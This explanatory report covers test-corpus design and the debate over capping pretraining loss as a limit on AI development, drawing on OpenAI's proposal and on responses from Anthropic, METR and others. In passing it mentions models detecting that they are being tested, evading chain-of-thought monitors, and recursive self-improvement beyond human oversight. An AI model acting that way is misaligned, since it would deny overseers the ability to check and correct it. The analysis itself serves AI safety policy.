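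Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell a remote risk from a likely one, but not to give a precise rate. They also compared forecasts with replies sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a test that takes different wordings into account. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

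The method assumes people will keep sending the same kinds of queries. An attacker who learns from failed attempts breaks this assumption. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while large services handle billions a day. Developers can partly address both problems by updating the forecast with queries from actual use.

### Plan for renewal

A test corpus goes out of date as its text leaks into training data and as language changes. Magnusson and colleagues point out that ordinary text is easy to renew because evaluators can just collect more, whereas questions with answers need new annotation. Paired texts also take work to renew, since someone has to write and check each pair. But replacing even ordinary text can mean retraining models. Paloma's researchers removed the test text from the data used to train their comparison models, so they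 would have to train those models again if the test text changed.

The evaluator should write down the collection rules at the start, use them for every edition, and rescore a few older models on each new edition. If those models' average loss is 0.12 nats lower on the new text, a new model that scores 0.10 nats below its predecessor's old result hasn't improved.

Researchers also need to repeat the validation over time, because a relationship between score and behavior found in one year's base models may not hold after developers change their training methods.

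### A checklist for a proposed corpus

A corpus that fails the first or sixth of these checks can't support a safety claim. Failing any of the others weakens the claim to a degree that depends on the use.

1. Does the proposal name a behavior that someone could count, and say where it would matter?
2. Do 50 randomly chosen items make sense to a careful reader? Many of the faults in CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet are obvious on reading.
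3. Is each group or domain large enough to report separately? Magnusson and colleagues aimed for 100,000 tokens per domain. For paired texts, it takes about 400 pairs before a score of 55% is two standard errors above 50%.
4. If the corpus uses pairs, does the difference remain when only the shared words count and the sentences are equally long?
5. Does the score predict the behavior among models with similar general loss?
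6. Has anyone compared the score with the behavior itself, in models that played no part in choosing the text? It takes about 30 models to detect a true correlation of 0.5 reliably.
7. Does the corpus catch a model that is known to have the fault? An evaluator can train a small model to behave badly on purpose and check that its score changes.
8. Who holds the text, when will they replace it, and which older models will link one edition to the next?

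## Using loss to set limits on AI development

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models and proposed that developers agree not to train models to losses below certain values until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. He treats loss as a measure of general capability, not of honesty or any other safety property.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI measured its models' losses on a fixed, held-out sample of its internal code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values as about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) associates the falling loss with new skills, from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and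 then results on open mathematical problems.

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, and that other methods mostly harness the intelligence pretraining has produced. On this view, loss would show how capable models are becoming even if AI systems did much of the research. He thinks a burst of advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that he expects AI to contribute.

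Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 if recent progress continues. He doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable, and models to detect more often that they are being tested or trained.

He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time they first use them, and on how to look for flaws in the argument that a model is safe. He also proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Further limits would follow. Tying loss to oversight makes sense if models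 with lower loss do more of their reasoning without writing it out, as OpenAI's research suggests.

Stanciuc points out that Pachocki names neither a value for the first limit nor a date. According to Davidmanheim, several people at OpenAI replied to critics that the company wasn't making a specific proposal.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for labs to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure, although no value of the loss corresponds to human ability. Loss could still define the successive limits if developers used other tests to compare models at each limit with humans.

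Pachocki names four difficulties himself. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list them in an assessment for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development:

1. *Comparison between labs.* Companies use different test texts and tokenizers.
2. *Distance from practical tests.* A loss of 0.70 doesn't tell a developer whether a model can break into a power company's network.
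3. *Progress outside pretraining.* Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable at the same loss.
4. *An unknown floor.* Nobody knows the entropy of the test text, so nobody knows how much further the loss can fall.

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the comparison problem fairly easily with a shared test. They regard the second and fourth difficulties as questions about when to apply a limit, which don't worry them much because they think AI development should slow down now. That reasoning won't persuade a developer who disagrees and wants to know why the limit should be 0.70 instead of 0.65. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and there is no obvious reason to expect better predictions for the next limit.

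Not knowing the entropy also matters more with each new limit, because the same reduction in loss removes a larger share of a model's own error as the loss approaches the entropy.

### How soon a limit would matter

For METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's curve, which covers 13 models, and found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. The ratio between the two rates depends on how the trend is fitted, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

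These rates lead to very different forecasts of when OpenAI will reach the range that concerns Pachocki. The table starts from GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026 with a loss of 0.761.

| Assumed rate | Fall per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's fit since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months | 6 months |
| Average from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | about 0.057 | 13 months | 17 months |
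| METR's fit before February 2026 | 0.022 | 2.8 years | 3.7 years |

A limit at 0.70 would take effect in spring 2027 at the first rate and in the second half of 2029 at the last rate.

One plausible explanation of the bend implies that the recent rate won't last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ordinary research it had accumulated, and then used its spare computing power for several larger training runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but considers it the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

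The individual losses fit gw's account well. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out months apart. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining then hardly improved for about three years, up to GPT-5.2. The rate of 0.022 is therefore an average over a sharp drop and a long plateau. If the plateau was one company's setback and the steep fall was the recovery, the four-year average in the middle row may be the best guide. But a recovery could also be followed immediately by the AI-assisted advances that Pachocki expects in 2027, which would keep the rate high.

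In a December 5 note, which Techkoll summarizes, METR researchers report no similar bend in either Epoch AI's capability index or METR's own. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. This would fit OpenAI's history if longer reasoning drove its progress during the plateau and better pretraining drove some of it in 2026. The researchers present this only as a possible explanation, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. If they are right, capability could also keep rising at its usual pace while a limit held the loss constant.

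### Whether the bend is real

OpenAI's small test sample gives some support to Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. But the sample would have to be very small to produce the bend by chance, because every model predicts the same text. Suppose it has 100 files, and the improvement from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra varies between files with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats. The standard error of the average improvement is then 0.02 nats, while the measured improvement is 0.141 nats. A small sample could easily shift the apparent date of the bend by a few months, but is unlikely to have created the bend.

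Ord's objection to using code is harder to dismiss. If OpenAI trained its recent models on more code, their loss on code would fall faster than their general ability rose. Ivanov checked this with open-weight models and got similar results whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mix of other material. He concludes that the choice of code doesn't matter much.

This is reassuring about code in general but less so about OpenAI's sample, which comes from a single source. The open-weight developers also had no access to OpenAI's internal code. If OpenAI trains newer models on later parts of the same codebase, those models will learn its function names and its programmers' habits, which would lower their loss on the older sample even if none of the test text was copied.

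METR's post discusses what additional data would help interpret the curve, and the competing explanations suggest some candidates. Losses on recent prose would show whether code is a special case, and a margin of error for each point would show how precisely anyone can date the bend. Testing gw's explanation would require knowing when each pretraining run ended and how much compute it used. If the loss since February is about what one would extrapolate from OpenAI's earlier models for that much compute, the bend came mostly from larger training runs and is little evidence of better methods.

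### Anthropic's curve

On December 4, Kaplan called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own losses in response. Faisal reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. This supports the view that the plateau before 2026 was specific to OpenAI.

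Kaplan warns against comparing the two companies' values, because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026, or about 0.022 a year. METR's figure for OpenAI before the bend is the same, but the companies may not have progressed equally fast, because the same fall could represent a large advance on one company's data and a small one on the other's.

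The shapes of the curves are easier to compare, because each company is compared only with its own past to see whether it is now progressing faster. Between the internal Claude models of August and November 2026, the loss fell by 0.013, more than twice the average pace since 2024. But two models three months apart are too few to establish a trend, especially since they may differ in size.

### Kaplan's three drawbacks

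*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the three drawbacks that Kaplan sees in using loss as a limit. He thinks that loss misses progress from reinforcement learning, that developers could get around the limit, and that the limit could push them towards riskier kinds of training.

Kaplan notes that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. A limit of 0.89, for example, would have blocked GPT-4.5 but not o3. Larsen and colleagues reply that missing some kinds of progress makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, and Pachocki himself wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. A better defense of blocking GPT-4.5 is that if OpenAI had given its base model the same post-training as o3, the result would probably have been stronger than either model. A limit on base models restricts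 what developers can later build from them, even when the first product is unimpressive.

Kaplan's point still reduces the expected benefit of a limit, since Ivanov's estimate implies that a limit would at most halve the pace of progress. The effect could be different for leading companies, because under a limit they could improve only through post-training and longer reasoning. They might run out of gains on an old base model, or they might find more by trying harder.

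The push towards reinforcement learning is the most important of the three drawbacks for safety. Kaplan thinks this kind of training carries a greater risk of misalignment, partly because training environments can be faulty. If a company can't use its computing power for a larger base model, reinforcement learning is an obvious alternative. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to invest in it, so it is hard to say how much a limit would add to this push. But a developer that accepts a limit on loss should expect to check its training environments more, and a common standard could require this.

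Kaplan would track three other things alongside the loss:

- the overall capability of the finished model
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

His choice reflects his main aim of preventing recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems develop ever better AI systems while people lose track of the process. Loss provides little information about whether people still control that process, so his additions address a real gap.

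Capabilities are also harder to measure than loss. METR's researchers have had trouble with capability tests, and the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes the words "are getting harder to measure". A test of whether a model can evade monitoring may fail if the model recognizes the test.

It is hard to establish how much research has sped up, even with inside access. Anthropic showed METR confidential evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it. If a limit depended on this measure alone, people could easily dispute whether a company had reached it.

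### What would continue under a limit

Larsen and colleagues analyzed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would help, but less than other ways of slowing AI development.

One of their concerns is that post-training alone could plausibly turn one of today's base models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then probably build still more capable systems despite the limit. If so, a limit on loss would not prevent the kind of self-improvement that worries Kaplan. They are unsure how much further post-training can go without better base models, and nobody outside the leading companies has the data to settle the question.

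They also worry about unused algorithmic progress. A limit on finished models doesn't stop researchers from finding better training methods, which a company could save until the limit ends. Someone could also steal or leak the methods, and a company that broke the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly.

Suppose a company's loss would normally fall by 0.15 a year, and a limit holds it at 0.70 for one year. Research continues at 60% of its usual pace, because the company can't try its ideas in a full-size model. When the limit ends, the next model can go straight to 0.61. Without the limit, the company would have reached 0.55, so the limit delays progress by a lasting five months or so. The drawback is a sudden jump equal to seven months of normal progress, at a time when people may not be ready for it.

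Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what people do with the extra time. Larsen and colleagues argue that stored-up progress makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the delay prevents. They add that the jump may never happen if the limit lasts or if developers lift it gradually. In the example, allowing the loss to fall by 0.02 a month after the limit ends would spread the jump over four or five months.

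Other ways of slowing development have a similar problem. A company that moves computing power away from research can move it back, and one that delays releases will have stronger models ready to release later. Larsen and colleagues would still support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. That would address the cause of the problem, but compliance would be much harder to check because outsiders would have to monitor the research as well as its results.

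Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, calls restricting which models companies may create a fundamentally bad way to slow development, because research continues. He prefers limits on computing power or mandatory delays before deployment. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. This is a serious problem for any limit that ends at a milestone. Companies that set the milestone low will pass it without being much safer, but if they set it high, the limit may last so long that someone abandons it.

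### Enforcement and a shared test

A developer could raise its model's reported loss without reducing the model's ability by as much, and according to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues agree that this is a weakness but expect people to notice flagrant cases, after which developers could improve the standard. Davidmanheim thinks a base model's loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, but Stein-Perlman disagrees.

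Unless companies trust one another, someone has to check that they comply with a loss limit. Larsen and colleagues want skilled auditors who can examine the training methods and data and test whether a model has abilities that its loss doesn't reflect. An auditor could also look for models whose task scores are unusually high for their loss. That would be a reason to investigate but not proof of manipulation, since legitimate differences in training data and methods can have the same effect. In unclear cases, the auditor should have the authority to judge a model by its tested abilities instead of its loss.

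Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests how such access might work. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Such redactions might be acceptable for a loss limit, because the public mainly needs to know whether a model passed, and the auditor could confirm that without revealing how the company trained it.

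The companies would also need a common scale. Converting their scores to bits per byte would remove most of the effect of different tokenizers. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make one test dataset for all the leading companies, and they note that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge the results.

Even on the same test text, scores aren't fully comparable between companies with different training data. If the text is mostly code, a company that specializes in code will reach the limit sooner than an equally capable competitor. The third party should therefore use several kinds of text with fixed weights, and the companies should agree on these before anyone knows the scores. They will probably still disagree somewhat, because any choice of text will favor some of them.

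A limit also changes companies' incentives. A company that uses its loss to advertise progress benefits if test text leaks into its training data, but under a limit, the same leak would bring it closer to having to stop. The third party still has to keep the text private, because a leak into only one company's data would make the comparison unfair.

Until a shared test exists, each company could set limits on its own scale. Don't Worry About the Vase accepts that scores would not be comparable between companies at first, because the trend across each company's own models is still informative. But a limit defined relative to each company's current loss would preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead, so its competitors would have little reason to agree. Absolute limits would avoid this problem, but they require a common scale.

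### Loss, compute and capability tests

A limit on AI development can be based on loss, on training compute (the number of calculations a training run uses), or on capability tests of the finished model.

| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows the result | Before training | During pretraining, with forecasts beforehand | After post-training |
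| Includes better pretraining methods | No | Yes | Yes |
| Includes gains from post-training | Only if the limit covers that compute | No | Yes |
| Identifies a particular danger | No | No | Yes, if a suitable test exists |

A compute limit is the easiest to plan around and needs no test text, but it weakens as developers find ways to do more with the same compute. If better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by two thirds each year, then after two years under a fixed limit, a developer could match a model that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier, so a limit at that level would have missed them. Tenobrus of METR, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, prefers loss to compute for this reason. A cap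 on all the compute a company uses for research would be different because it would also slow the search for better methods.

Capability tests most directly measure the abilities people worry about, but developers get the results late. By the time a company finds that its finished model has a dangerous ability, someone could already steal the model or use it inside the company. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Lorica observes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

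Loss gives an earlier warning because a developer can forecast it from smaller models and track it throughout pretraining, and so can stop a run before the model crosses a limit. This makes loss better suited to deciding when to test than to deciding whether a model is safe. For example, companies could agree to pause a run each time the loss falls 0.02 below that of any model they have fully tested. They would then apply their strongest post-training to a copy of the checkpoint, test it for dangerous abilities and evasion of monitoring, and continue only if it passed. They would also need to repeat the tests after any major change in post-training, because a jump in capability like the one from GPT-4o to o3 would not trigger a pause.
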